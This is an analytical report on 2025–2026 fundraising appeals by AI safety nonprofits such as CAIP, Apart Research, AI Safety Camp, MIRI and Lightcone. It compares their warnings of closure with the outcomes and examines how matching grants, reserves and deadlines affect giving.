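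Taylor joined Forethought after three years at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), according to her Forethought biography. Forethought's growth therefore created part of the gap that CLR was asking donors to fill, and a donor who added the two requests would have counted some of the same scarce people twice. CLR has supplied people to other organisations for years. In its 2023 appeal, it listed former fellows who had gone on to Redwood Research and Longview, among others, and presented this as a benefit of funding CLR.

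Forethought has a reasonable answer. Several institutions that employed people for this sort of research have closed, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Global Priorities Institute, and the Open Philanthropy team where Davidson worked. An applicant whom Forethought rejected in 2025 had few similar jobs to go to, so more of the work would have been lost than if Tern were one of a dozen such employers. The argument is stronger for a specialist in space governance than for someone like Browne, who already had an influential post at a funder.

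A harder problem is that only Forethought can judge how good the missing hires would have been, because outsiders can't read the applications. Coefficient Giving and Longview vouched for Forethought as a whole, but that doesn't show that the last researcher on its list would have been a good hire. Readers disagree even about the value of its published work. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, wrote that it had been one of the biggest influences on his own. In 2026 another reader on Manifund objected to Forethought's paper on whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development. The answer depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time researchers double their cumulative effort. If that number is above one, progress accelerates by itself, and if it is below one, progress fades. The paper's estimates for computer vision run from 0.8 to 2.4, so they include both outcomes.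 The reader asked what finding would ever convince Forethought that a major part of its agenda was wrong. Outsiders who can't settle the value of papers they have read have little hope of judging the work that future hires would produce.

An organization may also turn away good applicants for reasons other than a lack of money. CLR received a record number of applications for its 2025 summer fellowship but took only four people, keeping the group small so that each fellow would get enough of its researchers' time.

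How an organisation uses the money it already has is better evidence than its opinion of its applicants. A director who believes the next researcher is exceptional can make the offer and accept a shorter runway, and by its own figures Forethought could have done this. If it didn't, it valued the researcher less than a couple of months of runway. If it did, it already employs the people it feared losing, and the gift meant to pay for them extended its runway instead.

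## Small groups that said they would close or shrink without donations

Forethought could choose between hiring another researcher and keeping enough cash to operate for longer, but in May 2025 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, had only about a month of cash left. It had about $150,000 and was spending $133,000 a month. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe (2025), wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he would lay off the whole team at the end of the month unless CAIP received new money.

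CAIP did close. Two other small groups, Apart Research and AI Safety Camp, published similar warnings but carried on with much less money than they had asked for.

### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and reached ten staff in January 2025. Its main proposal was a bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI systems hire private auditors and let a small government office block a system's release if the audit was inadequate. Staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Green-Lowe said three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. He couldn't name the offices without breaking Washington etiquette, and none of the bills passed.

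Raising money had been easy in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that finding and recruiting an employee took about 80 hours, while raising the money for that person's annual salary took about one. He hired as fast as he could find suitable people. In 2025 he asked eight funders and donors for money, including Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI, and got none. According to Green-Lowe, none of them offered a specific criticism. Some said they had better opportunities or no longer believed in politics as a route to AI safety, and others had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't worth funding.

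The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) also posted an appeal on Manifund at about this time, *Support CAIP's 3-month project on reducing chem-bio AI risk*, which lists its income for the previous twelve months. Of the $545,000 total, SFF gave $288,000, a private donor gave $250,000 and everyone else gave $7,000. That total would pay for about four months of CAIP's work.

In its Manifund appeal, CAIP asked for $400,000 to spend three months warning Congress that AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons. CAIP's entire budget for three months was $399,000, so fully funding the project would also keep the organisation open for a quarter. CAIP openly told donors that the money would pay its core staff and extend its runway. But on Manifund it said that without more money it would have to "downsize" and slow down considerably, whereas Green-Lowe told forum readers it would shut. A donor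 who saw only the Manifund page could reasonably have expected a smaller CAIP to survive.

Green-Lowe argued that a smaller CAIP would not work. Its two lobbyists already covered 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees, and they relied on colleagues who knew the policy details, organised supporters and dealt with the press. Non-staff costs made up less than 10% of the budget. When CAIP offered lower salaries in 2024, it attracted candidates with what he called serious and obvious problems.

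Yet CAIP had managed with five or fewer full-time staff for most of its first year. Green-Lowe replied that the missing roles had hurt CAIP, because congressional offices asked whom it represented and got no persuasive answer. One prospective donor pointed out that a group unable to shrink will probably have the same trouble whenever its income dips.

By May it was too late for cuts to make much difference. Cutting staff could have saved CAIP only if it had begun several months earlier, when Green-Lowe still expected his usual donors to give. Halving spending on May 1 would have made the cash last until early July, but SFF, CAIP's largest funder over the past year, would probably not pay any new grant until September or October. Green-Lowe named four other possible sources, including a private donor whose pledge depended on the tax authorities approving a charity that CAIP was setting up.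 Even if all five gave close to the most he could hope for, the money would barely cover the year.

The late appeal also made each gift riskier. Someone who gave $1,000 in the second week of May might have paid for a few hours of work at an organisation that closed anyway. Manifund reduces this risk by returning donors' money when a project misses its minimum, which was $50,000 for CAIP. Gifts made directly to CAIP, the route Green-Lowe suggested first, had no such guarantee.

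Donations did not keep the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) open. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, CAIP's newsletter, Kraus announced that CAIP was closing for lack of funding but that new donations might revive it. CAIP doesn't seem to have published what the appeals raised. Its Manifund account shows a balance of zero and lists the weapons project as still waiting for a signed grant agreement. The newsletter sent one more issue, a month after the announcement, which described CAIP's operations as paused. A year later, the newsletter's entry in the Reletter directory listed nothing newer.

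A former employee later wrote a post-mortem that was more critical of CAIP than the appeal was. Several people who knew the funders had told the employee that much of CAIP's difficulty came from its own shortcomings. The most common criticism was that it had hired too quickly, which left people in jobs that didn't suit them and the team short of technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early. The employee still thought that funders set too high a bar for advocacy, and said nobody consulted for the post-mortem had argued that CAIP did more harm than good.

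If that criticism is right, donors who wrote cheques after half an hour in 2024 paid for the rapid hiring that contributed to other donors' refusals in 2025. This would also explain why Green-Lowe found the change so sudden.

In a forum discussion about Apart Research, a commenter asked whether other funders had followed Open Philanthropy in abandoning CAIP. Another replied that several funders who were happy to disagree with Open Philanthropy had considered CAIP and declined for their own reasons. The second commenter didn't name the funders or give their reasons, so the reply is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the post-mortem.

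CAIP's warning that no other organisation would continue its work was too broad, because several groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Network, kept lobbying Congress about AI. The former employee claimed more narrowly that no remaining advocacy group was developing a bill as ambitious as CAIP's, and compiled internal documents for anyone who wanted to try again.

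### Apart Research

Apart Research had money only until June 2025 and set its Manifund appeal to close on 30 June. It runs weekend hackathons where people anywhere in the world can try AI safety research. Its Studio programme helps the best teams turn their ideas into proposals over about four weeks. Apart then supports some of them as fellows for several months while they write papers.

Apart Research asked for $954,800, enough to pay eight full-time staff and run its programmes for a year. It also said what it could do with less.

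| Raised | What Apart expected to do |
|---|---|
| $120,000 | Keep its place in the field and expand its automated tools for research and field-building, but cut staff and all programmes |
| $238,700 | Continue research and events for three months |
| $477,400 | Continue until the end of 2025 |
| $954,800 | Continue into 2026 |

Apart asked for about 40% more than the $680,000 it had raised over the previous twelve months. It said it would have to disband its team if it did not raise enough money.

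A past donor asked how Apart Research had got into this position, and whether it had lost a big grant or hired too many people without building up savings. In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* (2025), a member of Apart's leadership replied that the group had done better than its last grant from the Long-Term Future Fund required and had felt sure of another. By Apart's account, the person who assessed the application rated it second among the grants under review, but the fund was itself short of money and turned the application down because of the size of the grant. Open Philanthropy had made several smaller grants but hadn't supported Apart's growth, for reasons Apart found hard to understand. Slow decisions by funders then left little time to organise a campaign.

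In the same reply, Apart admitted that it had set its size by assuming its funding trend from 2022 to 2024 would continue, which it didn't. It also admitted spending too little time meeting funders in San Francisco and London, where it could have answered their doubts before they made a decision. Grants for particular research projects were fairly easy to get, but Apart lacked general support for the organisation itself.

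With three weeks left in the campaign, donors had offered Apart Research $346 on Manifund, where it needed at least $10,000 to receive anything. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — Total Funding Raised* puts the campaign's total at $619,921 by its close in July 2025, or 65% of the target, and cites the campaign's own page. The site ran two automated checks on the figure, and only one confirmed it. It isn't clear who gave most of the money.

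Apart Research raised $619,921, enough to employ eight people for almost eight months at the planned rate of spending. It seems to have chosen a smaller team for longer, and had about four full-time staff by November 2025. If total pay fell by half and the other costs in the appeal stayed the same, a year would cost $609,200, slightly less than Apart raised. Apart hasn't described its decision this way. The appeal named only six staff, one of them part-time, so some of the eight posts may have been vacant and the team may have shrunk by less than half.

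The totals Apart published before and after the campaign suggest which work it protected.

| Total since Apart began | Mid-2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hackathons | 42 | 45 |
| Hackathon participants | over 3,500 | over 5,000 |
| People through the Studio | 40 | 45 |
| Fellows | 105 | 105 |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 22 | 22 |
| Job placements | 26 | 30 |

Apart's hackathons are cheap to expand because they run online and sponsors donate computing time. They grew quickly, and one that November drew more than 1,000 people. The total for the fellowship, which takes far more staff time per person, didn't rise. Apart may not have updated every figure, since it also reported a new paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and five hackathons since June, though its totals include only three. But it said a lack of capacity had prevented a second NeurIPS paper and that it couldn't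 support all the qualified applicants for its programmes.

After the campaign, Apart Research told donors that its co-founder, Esben Kran, had become chairman and interim chief executive while he built Seldon, a for-profit sister company. It also told them that the board was looking for a successor. In November, Apart asked for $80,000 to hire someone for communications, $90,000 for a research manager and $100,000 for an engineer, and no longer mentioned closing. It is unclear whether it filled any of those posts in 2026.

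### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has said more than once that its next edition might not happen. The camp puts people into small research teams for a few months, online and part-time, so they can try AI safety work without leaving a job or degree.

AI Safety Camp's trouble, like Lightcone's, began with FTX. In *Funding case*, published around the end of 2023, the organisers said they had frozen $255,000 from FTX in case the bankruptcy estate demanded it back. They had also frozen a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator had to leave, and the other two ran the ninth edition as volunteers. The camp still had $99,000 from SFF, but only for participants' stipends. The organisers said they would put the camp on hold indefinitely unless they received donations.

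A month later, AI Safety Camp reported one gift of €5,000 and offers totalling $7,000 on Manifund. It had to raise another $21,000 or Manifund would return the $7,000. The organisers thought they could run a minimal version with $28,000, helping research leads get started and leaving them to manage the rest. They said they had no savings left to live on if they volunteered again.

The tenth edition went ahead, but the organisers then had to raise money for the eleventh. In January 2025 Remmelt Ellen, one of the two organisers, published a post titled *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"*. According to Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, the organisers could support ten projects without a full programme for $15,000, or run the edition with 25 projects for $40,000. Adding a third organiser would raise the cost to $70,000. The official target of $300,000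 would pay for 40 projects with stipends.

Linda Linsefors, the other organiser, calculated that stipends made up 76% of the full $300,000 cost, or about $228,000, leaving $72,000 for everything else. When donations stood at $45,115, the camp had reached only 15% of its target but could still run most of its programme. Comparing only those two totals would have made the appeal look like a bad failure. One reader suspected that the $300,000 goal discouraged people by making a small gift look pointless.

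SFF then gave the camp much more than its donors had. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* lists a 2025 grant of $90,000 plus up to $110,000 in matching money. AI Safety Camp told donors in January 2026 that up to $90,000 of the match remained, and said in a later notice that $50,000 remained and that the match was open until 31 March. If those figures describe the same pledge, donors had given about $60,000 in matched gifts by then, and the camp had secured around $210,000, roughly 70% of it from SFF.

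If donors used up the rest of the match, the total would have reached $310,000, enough for the full version with stipends. It is unclear whether they did. Either way, the camp entered 2026 in a much stronger financial position than at any time since the FTX collapse, mostly because of one institutional funder.

### How the warnings compared with what happened

Lightcone passed its survival threshold, but these three groups all received less than they wanted, so their warnings can be compared with what followed.

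| Appeal | Money sought | Stated alternative | Known to have come in | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP, May 2025 | $1.6M a year, or $400,000 for three months | Lay off the whole team | No published total | Closed |
| Apart Research, June 2025 | $954,800 | Disband the team | $619,921 | About four staff five months later |
| AI Safety Camp, tenth edition | $28,000 for a minimal version | Indefinite pause | €5,000, and offers of $7,000, in the first month | Edition ran |
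| AI Safety Camp, eleventh edition | $300,000, or $40,000 for a basic version | Ten projects and no full programme at $15,000 | $45,115 at one point | Enough for the basic version |

The groups that survived could fall back on a cheaper version of their work. AI Safety Camp could drop the stipends, and Apart could keep its hackathons and mentor fewer people. CAIP's director believed that a lobbying team half the size would lose the credibility it needed to be useful. He may have been wrong, but he had already tried working with fewer people and would have had to run the smaller group himself.

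Tax rules probably also affected how much the two groups raised. Apart worked through a sponsoring charity, while CAIP had chosen a legal form that let it lobby freely. Donations to groups of that kind aren't tax-deductible in the United States, and many foundations and employers' matching schemes can't support them. Both groups asked at short notice, but Apart raised more in its campaign than CAIP had received in the previous year.

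AI Safety Camp has survived several warnings about its funding, but that doesn't show that the organisers exaggerated. The ninth edition ran because two people worked without pay, after they had already lost a colleague. Their decision to continue once doesn't show that they would have done it again. Outsiders can't check how much longer they are willing to volunteer, and they may not know themselves.

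Apart's warning was also less dramatic than its headline suggested, because the appeal included a table of what smaller amounts would fund. Apart raised part of its target and ran a partial programme, roughly as the table indicated, but it spread the money over more months and fewer people.

### Closures and rescues with no public record

Arkose nearly closed without a public appeal. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held one-to-one calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals, such as professors and research engineers, to help them move into AI safety. About half gave feedback straight after the first call, and 78% of them said the call had sped up their involvement in the field. Even if none of the people who didn't reply would have said the same, that is about 40% of everyone Arkose spoke to.

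For about a year, Arkose applied to every major funder that supports this kind of work, and to several smaller ones. It then announced publicly that it would have to wind down within weeks. One reader took the post's title to mean that the decision was final, so Arkose changed it. Arkose posted a project on Manifund only after another reader suggested the site. It later closed, saying that with so little money left and hardly any feedback from funders, it preferred to stop rather than guess how to reshape its work.

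If Arkose had skipped that last attempt, it would have left a closure notice but no record of a request. A group that also skipped the notice would leave only a website that nobody updates. There are probably several such groups. Apart told its donor in a reply that other AI safety organisations had suddenly lost funding throughout 2023, 2024 and 2025, that a small circle of people knew which ones, and that it wouldn't name them.

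Groups at risk of closing have good reasons to keep quiet. Green-Lowe encouraged his staff to look for other jobs, and he warned donors that CAIP would probably have to replace some staff even if it survived. An organisation that still hopes for a grant may not want its employees, partners and competitors for talent to know that it has a month left. If it waits until it has nothing to lose, an appeal may come too late to work.

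Private donations that keep a group open are just as hard to trace. The AI Policy Network (AIPN), which lobbies Congress as CAIP did, asked for $100,000 on Manifund in 2025. It said it needed at least $400,000 to get through the rest of the year and was also applying elsewhere. The Manifund page can show gifts towards the $100,000, but not whether AIPN found the other $300,000 or what it cut if it didn't. CAIP's private donor gave $250,000 in a year, and the public learned of it only because CAIP listed its income when it was about to close. If that donor had given another $1 million in June, CAIP could have stayed open without explaining why, and its warning about closing would have looked insincere.

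## How targets, reserves, matches and deadlines shape the stated gap

The size of a fundraising target doesn't show how urgently an organization needs money. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) asked for $1.6 million in 2025, enough for a year of its work, when it could pay for only one more month. MIRI asked for $6 million, enough for about ten months, when it could already pay for seventeen.

### The targets in months of work

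The table divides each target, and the reserves behind it, by what the organisation's present work cost per month.

| Appeal | Target | Months requested | Months in reserve | What the money was mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP, May 2025 | $1.6M | 12 | 1 | Survival |
| Apart Research, June 2025 | $954,800 | 12 | about 1 | Survival |
| Lightcone, 2024 | $3M | 12 | under 1 | Survival |
| Lightcone, 2025 | $3M | 18 | under 1 | Survival for the first 8 months, then present work, then growth and a cushion |
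| Forethought, 2025 | $3.9M | 11 | 13 | Longer runway, and about $1.5M of growth |
| MIRI, 2025 | $6M | 10 | 17 | Cushion, and some growth |

For MIRI, the monthly cost comes from its 2025 spending. For Lightcone, it is what donors had to cover after the venue's income, including, for the 2024 appeal, the late interest payment. This makes Lightcone's funding look more secure than it is, because the venue's customers could stop paying. On its full costs of about $5.3 million a year, the $3 million it wanted in 2025 would cover seven months rather than eighteen. The table leaves out the Center on Long-Term Risk because converting its $400,000 into months requires a figure for its yearly spending.

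Most targets equal ten to twelve months of spending, whatever the organisation's size, probably because organisations budget by the year. Reserves vary much more and are a better guide to urgency. A gift of $500,000 would have covered about six months of spending at Apart, nearly four at CAIP, three at Lightcone in 2025 and less than one at MIRI.

### Setting the target high or low

A high target might lead someone thinking of giving $5,000 to a $6 million drive to feel that it is too little and give more, but the evidence for this kind of anchoring is weak. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List (2007) mailed letters to 50,083 past donors of an American civil-liberties group. To illustrate a matching grant, some letters used the donor's largest previous gift as the example, and others used a sum 25% or 50% larger. The size of the example made no meaningful difference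 to what people gave. However, they cite an experiment by other researchers in which hearing what a recent donor had given strongly influenced callers to a public radio station, so a real gift may anchor people better than a number the charity picks.

A high target also leaves a gap for a large donor to fill. In January 2026 MIRI's anonymous supporter gave $2.9 million, slightly more than the $2.6 million MIRI still needed to reach its target. If MIRI had asked for $3.4 million, it would have reached its target on New Year's Eve, leaving no gap for that donor to fill. It might have received the money anyway, since Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million after the target was met.

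A group that publicly misses its fundraising target may lose some of next year's grant as well as the missing donations. While MIRI's drive was going slowly, a part-time worker at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) said that a lack of interest from donors would tend to make SFF less keen on MIRI in future, though they couldn't say by how much. Large reserves can also put donors off, and MIRI had to explain why a group with $10 million needed more.

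Tiers let a nonprofit set a high target and a low one in the same appeal, so the remaining gap depends on which target is used. Forethought asked for $3.9 million but described $2.4 million as a more basic request. Lightcone Infrastructure set three levels and used the middle one as the goal on its donation page. The $1,457,155 it had received there was 104% of its survival threshold, 73% of that goal and 49% of the $3 million it hoped for.

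### How a matching grant works

A group that wants a match from SFF requests it in its grant application, proposing a matching rate, a deadline and the amount of outside donations it hopes to raise. It also says how much it would like as an ordinary grant before matching starts, and it can exclude a regular large donor so that the match applies only to new support.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives the example of a group that wants the first $35,000 as an ordinary grant, hopes to raise $50,000 from others and proposes a match of two dollars for each dollar raised. The match can't exceed $100,000.

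| SFF's award | Ordinary grant | Match |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | none |
| $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |

Groups accept this uncertainty partly because SFF's formula favours applicants who ask for a match. The formula first calculates what each group would receive without matching. It then estimates how much good that award would do alone, and how much it would do with the outside donations it is likely to draw. The second estimate divided by the first gives a multiplier, which raises the value the formula assigns to funding that group when it allocates the money again.

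If every dollar does equal good and donors claim the whole match, an award paid entirely as a one-to-one match has a multiplier of two, because each SFF dollar comes with one from outside. Under the same assumptions, the multiplier is five if SFF pays 25 cents per dollar raised and 1.25 if it pays four dollars. Real multipliers are smaller, since extra money usually does less good than the first dollars and the formula allows for matches that donors don't fully claim. Even so, a group has a reason to propose a lower match rate, which makes the match harder to claim but helps the group win a larger award.

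SFF pays matching money after each quarter ends, once it has checked the group's donation records, so a match doesn't help a group that can't pay its staff in January. SFF also won't send less than $10,000 of matching money for a quarter. To receive anything, a group must therefore raise $10,000 in a quarter if its match is one to one, or $80,000 at Lightcone's rate of 12.5%. Modeling Cooperation told its donors about the $10,000 threshold and said the full match would fund its team for seven months.

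Paying a grant as a match also enlarges the stated gap. MIRI calculated its $6 million gap from the $10 million it would hold if nobody gave anything more. If SFF had paid its $1.6 million as an ordinary grant before the appeal, MIRI would have expected to hold $11.6 million, and with the same needs its gap would have been $4.4 million.

### Whether the match money would have come anyway

In 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell decided not to offer donation matching. It knew of people planning six-figure gifts who would happily have called them matches, but they were going to give anyway, so GiveWell thought it would be dishonest to promise to double other people's donations. GiveWell's *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving* calls this illusory matching and guesses that it is the norm. Other matches do depend on what people give. In coordination matching, a funder pays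 part of a project's cost only if others pay the rest. In influence matching, a funder withholds money unless others give, in order to sway them.

A real match can still make no difference to the charity. In *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*, the blogger jefftk (2015) imagines a foundation that finds a good organisation $5 million short. The foundation offers to match up to $2.5 million and privately plans to cover any remaining shortfall. If donors give $100,000, the foundation matches it and then pays another $4.8 million. If donors give $2 million, it matches that and then pays another $1 million. The organisation ends up with $5 million either way, and the donors have only saved the foundation money.

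SFF's matches look more real than that. MIRI told donors it would receive SFF's money only if donations matched it. The part-time SFF employee said any unclaimed money would go back to Jaan Tallinn, and guessed that without a match MIRI would have received somewhat less, but not much less. That suggests MIRI gave up a nearly certain grant for a conditional one of about the same size. SFF's published aims include encouraging other donors to give more, which makes this influence matching in GiveWell's terms.

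Whether an individual donor's gift brings in matching money also depends on the cap. MIRI's donors gave $1,802,437, about $200,000 more than they needed to claim the full $1.6 million match. The true margin was probably smaller, because SFF counts only money that arrives before the deadline and MIRI's first count was just over $1.6 million. If the margin was $50,000, no single gift smaller than that brought in any matching money, although the donors together brought in all of it.

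Lightcone's match added only 12.5 cents per dollar, but donations fell about $1 million short of the cap, so every additional dollar did bring in the extra 12.5 cents. Donors may notice whether a match will apply to their gift. Higgs (2024), in *Increasing Charitable Donations Using Subsidies*, found signs that a fundraiser's details affect whether people believe their gift will be matched, and therefore how they respond.

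The matching money a donor unlocks also has other uses. Suppose someone gives MIRI $1,000 and Tallinn adds $1,000 that he would otherwise have given to another safety group. If the donor thinks that group is 80% as good a use of money, the match is worth $200 to them, not $1,000. SFF's total budget isn't fixed in advance, so Tallinn might instead have kept the money for a later year.

GiveWell objected to influence matching because it can draw people away from the charity they think best, and because responding to it encourages funders to attach conditions to gifts they would otherwise make freely. A reader replied that the funder pays for this influence with its own money and that small donors benefit from its vetting of the charity. GiveWell's author answered that the vetting is a separate matter. This seems right, since an ordinary public grant would show the funder's approval just as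 well.

Another reader had helped fund a match for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and had said he would spend any unclaimed part of his money on partying. This made his condition credible, but GiveWell's author thought it sounded like extortion. GiveWell later offered its own match of up to $1,000 for each new donor who came from its podcast advertisements, partly to learn which advertisements worked. In 2020 it asked potential matching donors to confirm that they wouldn't have given the money otherwise. In *GiveWell Donation Matching*, jefftk called this better than the usual practice but complained that GiveWell was essentially taking the donors' word for it.

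### How donors respond to matches and early gifts

Karlan and List designed their mailing mainly to test matching. A third of the letters had no matching offer. In the rest, another member offered to add one, two or three dollars for each dollar given, up to a limit that also varied. Within a month, 1.8% of the people without an offer had given, compared with 2.2% of those with one. Not counting the match, the average raised per letter was 81 cents without an offer and 97 cents with one.

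Offering to match each dollar with more than one dollar made no difference. Letters offering a one-to-one match raised 94 cents each, two-to-one letters raised $1.03 and three-to-one letters raised 94 cents, differences too small to distinguish from chance. The limit on the match did not matter either. The whole effect of offering a match came from states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where the offer raised giving by 55%, although the charity was liberal.

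With one-to-one matching, the matching donor owed 94 cents per letter, while other people gave about 12 cents more than they would have without an offer, so each dollar of match attracted about 13 cents in extra donations. SFF explains the appeal of matching with the example of a $100,000 pledge that attracts another $100,000, but some of the second $100,000 would probably have come anyway. SFF's rules count donations that people had promised before the pledge existed, and donations from people who never heard of it.

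If MIRI's donors had responded to matching as the donors in Karlan and List's study did, they would have given about $1.56 million without the match, and SFF's $1.6 million would have attracted about $240,000 in extra donations. The comparison is loose because Karlan and List left out anyone who had ever given more than $1,000, while the average gift to MIRI in 2025 was about $5,000.

Matches below one to one have a worse record. In *Small matches and charitable giving*, Karlan, List and Shafir (2011) tested offers of one dollar for each dollar given and one dollar for every three on nearly 20,000 past donors, and found only weak evidence that matching helped. An offer below one to one could even do harm when the letter also used a high example gift of $75. This is a reason to doubt that Lightcone's 12.5% match persuaded many people, though it would have brought in money even if it persuaded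 nobody.

Money already in hand seems to have a larger effect on giving. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, wrote to 3,000 households in Florida for a university that wanted computers for a new research centre. They divided the households into six groups and asked each to help buy one $3,000 computer. The letters stated that the university already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price, and half of the letters also promised a refund if the group didn't raise the rest.

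| Already raised | Still needed | Households that gave | Average gift | Given by two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | 3.7% | $15 | $581 |
| 33% | $2,000 | 6.4% | $26 | $1,668 |
| 67% | $1,000 | 8.2% | $40 | $3,260 |

The groups asked to raise the least gave the most, and both groups asked for $1,000 gave well over that amount. The experiment can't show whether people gave more because they trusted a project that already had support or because they liked to finish something, since the money still needed fell as the money in hand rose. Either explanation would favour opening an appeal with a large gift. Lightcone's 2024 drive opened with $150,000, 5% of its target and a smaller share than any in the experiment.

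Refunds raised total giving by 21%. They seemed to make donors give larger amounts but didn't increase the number of donors. Manifund's refund rule works similarly.

In a field experiment reported in *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, Rondeau and List found that challenge gifts, which a lead donor makes unconditionally and announces to encourage others, increased donations, while matches didn't. In *Results from a survey of people’s views on donation matching*, respondents found challenges as compelling as matches and seemed to cut their giving less after a challenge reached its target than after a match ran out. If that holds for AI safety donors, SFF could give the same money unconditionally, announce it, and lose little of the encouragement. But it would give up one of its stated aims, which is to let other donors help decide how much a group deserves.

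Some evidence does favor matching. People respond more to a match than to a rebate, even though giving $50 that a funder doubles costs the same as giving $100 and getting $50 back. Clochard, Imai and colleagues pooled the results of earlier experiments and estimated that a 1% fall in the price of giving increases giving by 2.44% when the fall comes from a match and by 0.73% when it comes from a rebate. The difference was smaller in field experiments than in laboratory experiments.

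Much of this research concerns gifts of less than $100, while a few people supply most of the money in AI safety appeals. *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers*, by Levin, Levitt and List, covers more than 5,000 wealthy donors to a university. Evidence of a programme's quality influenced their giving, the price of giving mattered little, and they often took longer to respond than typical small donors. These findings suggest that a recommendation from Coefficient Giving may do more for Forethought than a match would, and that MIRI's large gifts of early 2026 may have been late responses to its December appeal.

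### Whether one group's appeal takes money from another's

A match that moves a donor's gift from one safety group to another widens the first group's funding gap as it narrows the second's. Meer looked for such shifts on DonorsChoose, a website where people pay for things that teachers request. Some requests qualified for matching because of their characteristics. Matching increased giving to those requests and did not appear to reduce giving to similar requests that didn't qualify.

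Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) found that major fundraising appeals increased donations to the charities that ran them, without reducing later donations to those charities. Donations to other charities also rose during the appeals but fell afterwards, so people had only given to them earlier than they otherwise would have.

These results are encouraging for December, when several safety groups appeal to the same readers, but the comparison is limited. Teachers' requests are small and the website has a great many donors, while AI safety has far fewer donors, some of whom set a fixed budget. One safety researcher told Lightcone that it was getting everything they had set aside that year for reducing existential risk, which left nothing in that budget for other groups.

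### What a deadline does to the count

Most of the donations to MIRI's 2025 drive arrived in its last week, so early projections were far too low. The Florida experiment also started slowly. List and Lucking-Reiley posted their letters between 29 November and 3 December 1999, asking for replies by the end of the year, and the earliest cheque was dated 12 December.

A low count in the middle of a drive can mislead donors. It may discourage people who prefer to support something that others already support. It also makes a match look more valuable, because donors can reasonably assume that the drive won't reach the matching cap and that their own gifts will bring in extra money. MIRI's donors had good reason to believe this in mid-December, but the final rush of donations may have made it false.

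SFF's matching rules can also affect when donors give. A donation counts only if the group receives it after SFF announces the match and before the deadline, though the donor can promise it earlier, while SFF is still considering the application. A group that expects a match therefore gains by asking a large donor to wait until the autumn. The delay would make its reserves look smaller and its gap larger when it published its appeal. Nothing suggests that any of these groups did this, but outsiders couldn't easily tell if one had.

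A deadline can bring forward a gift that a donor had planned for February, which makes the following spring look worse than it is. A count at the deadline can also miss people who mean to give later. About half of Lightcone's donors in 2024 preferred to wait until the new tax year, so a count on 31 December would have missed them.

### Saying that large funders cannot give

Lightcone told donors in 2025 that most large funders were unable to support it, and that this made it a very strong candidate for the most cost-effective donation they could make. If the claim about large funders is true, it suggests that no foundation is waiting to make up the difference, as in jefftk's example, so a private gift adds to what Lightcone can spend.

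Saying that a funder admired a group's work but couldn't support it also helps sell an appeal, because it turns a refusal into a reason to give. The budget gap would be the same if the funder thought the work was poor. The group has every reason to mention admiration, and funders seldom explain their refusals in public. CAIP's appeal, for example, did not mention the criticism that it had hired too quickly, which appeared in a former employee's post-mortem.

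Forethought's case is easier to check because it named the funders that had endorsed it, and either of them could contradict it. But the main text of the fundraising page on Forethought's website mentions Coefficient Giving's endorsement and not Good Ventures' refusal, so a reader might have assumed that Coefficient was also funding Forethought.

An appeal's claim that a funder "cannot" give may also be true only for one year or one route. Lightcone once felt unable to apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund but received a grant from it in 2025. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million under his own name after his foundation had stopped supporting some kinds of work. Donors who hear that a large funder can't give could ask which funder it is, what stops it, and whether the person whose money it spends could give another way.

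## What the appeals show about which work large funders cover

The seven main appeals of 2025 asked donors for about $16 million in total, less than 5% of what Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed to AI safety that year. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for one new organisation, Resolution, which is led by Geoffrey Irving and will work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Coefficient Giving could easily have afforded all seven appeals. If it left them to the public, the reason must be the kind of work, its quality, or limits on what the funder would pay for.

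### Who appealed and who didn't need to

| Kind of work | Groups that appealed in 2025 | Sum sought | SFF's 2025 award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public advocacy | MIRI | $6M | $1.61M |
| Community infrastructure | Lightcone | $3M | $1.31M |
| Conceptual research | Forethought, CLR | $4.3M | $0.30M |
| Training newcomers | Apart Research, AI Safety Camp | $1.25M | $0.20M |
| Lobbying | CAIP | $1.6M | none |

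None of these groups is mainly a technical research laboratory, although CLR runs experiments on language models and MIRI still does a little alignment research. Laboratories have found institutional money much more easily. FAR.AI, which does technical safety research and runs programmes to build the field, obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its backers included Coefficient Giving, SFF and Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It did so twelve days after their first conversation.

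Coefficient Giving chose these grants to publicise, and it funds other kinds of work too. In 2026 it hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* (2025) lists American policy advocacy among the underfunded areas that its AI team supported that year. Large funders therefore pay for both policy and training, and doing either doesn't automatically rule a group out for their funding.

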